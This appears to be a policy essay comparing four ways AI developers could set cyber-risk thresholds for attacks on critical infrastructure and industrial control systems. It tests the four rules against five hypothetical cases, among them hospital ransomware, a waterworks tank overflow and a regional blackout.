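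OT is a clearer category than critical infrastructure, but it is also very broad. An analyst, Thielemann, told TechTarget that any place where digital equipment meets the physical world could become a target, including an office building or a warehouse. Yeni Şafak mentions a French case in which hackers manipulated supermarket refrigeration to spoil food and start fires. Such a fire could kill people, but a tier restricted to power, water and hospitals would exclude the attack. Naming essential functions and setting a minimum loss would be much less arbitrary than using sector labels, but would still exclude the supermarket attack.

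Another objection to a separate tier is that most harm comes from ordinary attacks. Help Net Security counted roughly forty incidents in Kaspersky's review of industrial attacks for the second quarter of 2026. Most were phishing, backdoors and ransomware, and only a handful reached the machinery. Supporters of a separate tier can rightly answer that frequency isn't severity, but the hospital cases show that common attacks can be severe too.

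A narrow tier could also make the neglect worse. Evaluation teams have limited time and money, so if a policy puts operational technology (OT) at the top, managers can reasonably move staff from ransomware to OT. A company can then tell the public that it guards against infrastructure attacks while its model makes it easier to lock up a hospital's records. This is a prediction, and none of the security specialists cited here has shown it happening. It may be wrong, since a company could hire plant engineers without shrinking its ransomware team. The effect would be easiest to see in companies' budgets, which they don't publish.

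Strict rules for an infrastructure tier could also hurt the plants they are meant to protect. Nozomi argues that defenders who get early access to a model and understand their own environment can act on its findings before attackers do. If a developer restricted all help with industrial controllers, utilities with few engineers of their own would lose that advantage. Good access programmes would reduce the problem, but a waterworks with three staff may never apply to one.

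### Four ways to write the rule

A separate tier could cover, for instance, any model that could enable an attacker to take control of the physical process at an essential service. Such a tier is easy to explain to the public but harder for a developer to apply, because its wording describes an outcome and the developer can only test abilities. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD's account of discussions linked to the AI Action Summit, several participants raised the difficulty of translating between risk thresholds and capability thresholds. Somebody has to decide which test score means that a model could enable such an attack, and on present evidence that would be a guess.

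Treating infrastructure as an aggravating factor leaves the general cyber levels as they are. A developer rates each attack scenario by its ordinary harm and moves it up a level if an essential service would stop. American sentencing guidelines already do something like this. The factor applies equally whether the attack comes through a billing office or a pump. But like other rules that depend on the victim, it can't be applied to an exploit that has no target yet, and it risks counting the same loss twice.

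The third option is to test, as a separate capability, whether a model can turn access to control equipment into a lasting physical change, regardless of who owns the equipment. A high score would trigger its own safeguards, even for a model that is mediocre at hacking. PLCBench is a rough version of such a test, but a developer would need harder ones and engineers to design them. This kind of test also wouldn't measure a model's ability to cause damage through office computers.

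An incident-reporting trigger requires a developer to tell the government after its model has contributed to certain attacks. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) sets out a detailed version modelled on American rules in other "security-critical" sectors. A company would have to prepare a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system and then notify a government agency of incidents. The EU's two-day deadline for reporting disrupted infrastructure is a narrower example.

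Reporting rules depend on someone noticing the incident. CSO Online (2026) cites a Dragos estimate that fewer than one in ten OT networks have monitoring to detect intruders studying how to disrupt a process. Even if the true share were several times higher, many plants would miss such an intruder. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* adds that it is unclear what counts as an AI incident, which incidents companies should report, and whether the existing channels for cyber incidents are enough.

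### Five cases

Each case below assumes that a model supplied steps the attackers couldn't have managed alone.

- Criminals encrypt a pipeline company's billing system, and the owner stops the fuel for five days.
- Ransomware takes down one hospital's records for three weeks, and ambulances go elsewhere.
- An intruder at a utility finds an industrial gateway, guesses passwords, fails and leaves.
- Someone raises the target level in a small waterworks' tank, which overflows for 20 minutes until a worker shuts a valve.
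- Attackers command the breakers at many substations and keep a region dark for two days.

For the first three rules, the table shows whether the ability to help with such an attack would trigger the rule before release. For the reporting trigger, it shows whether the developer would have to report the attack afterwards. The separate tier covers only attacks on the control systems of essential services, and the reporting trigger covers interruptions to essential services.

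| Case | Separate tier | Aggravating factor | Tested capability | Reporting trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing ransomware halts a pipeline | No: the attackers touch no controller | Yes: fuel stops | No | Yes |
| Hospital outage | No, unless medical devices count as OT | Yes: care stops | No | Yes |
| Failed OT intrusion | Unclear: the attacker never controls anything | No: there is no harm to upgrade | No, though it is a reason to run the test | Only if attempts count |
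| Brief overflow at a small waterworks | Yes, unless the tier sets a minimum loss | Hardly: supply continues and the harm is tiny | Yes, at the easy end of the scale | Probably not: supply continues |
| Regional blackout | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The blackout is the case people most readily imagine when they ask for a separate tier. All four rules would cover it, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

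The pipeline and hospital cases both qualify under the aggravating factor and the reporting trigger, which depend on what people lost. Neither qualifies under the separate tier or the tested capability, which depend on how the attackers caused the loss. A drafter could widen the tier to include any attack that stops an essential service for long enough, but the tier would then be defined by harm and have no special connection to industrial equipment.

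The tested capability covers the attack that spilled water for 20 minutes at a small waterworks, but not the one that interrupted fuel supply for five days. That would be absurd as a ranking of harm, but it makes sense as a measurement of a model, because the skill of keeping a tank filling against its control logic transfers to bigger tanks. A high score on that test does not measure how bad any particular attack was.

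The failed intrusion in Monterrey did no physical harm, but an attempt like it shows what a model will suggest to a stranger inside a utility's network. A government could learn of this only through the reporting trigger, and only if the drafter includes attempts. The duty to report should fall on the developer as well as the utility, because the utility may not know that anybody tried, and the developer may have the conversation in its logs. Including attempts would produce many reports of trivial password guessing. Limiting the duty to attempts in which the model itself identified or tried to operate industrial equipment would cut that number considerably.

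None of the five cases needs the separate tier. Wherever the tier clearly applies, a threshold based on tested capability does too, and a policy can attach equally strict duties to a test result. A supporter might offer a sixth case, such as a model that a grid operator trained on its own network maps and fault records. It could be poor at controlling machinery in general but very dangerous to that grid, so a tier based on the target would catch it, while a general test of that skill might not. However, the grid operator would be responsible for guarding such a model, and most AI companies' policies cover only their own models.

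The hospital case is harder to cover. The reporting trigger comes too late for the patients, and the tested capability never applies. An aggravating factor helps before release only if the developer has written a hospital scenario and has some idea how many more hospitals a gang could attack with the model's help. For judging that increase, OpenAI's existing threshold for scale is more useful than anything written specifically about infrastructure.
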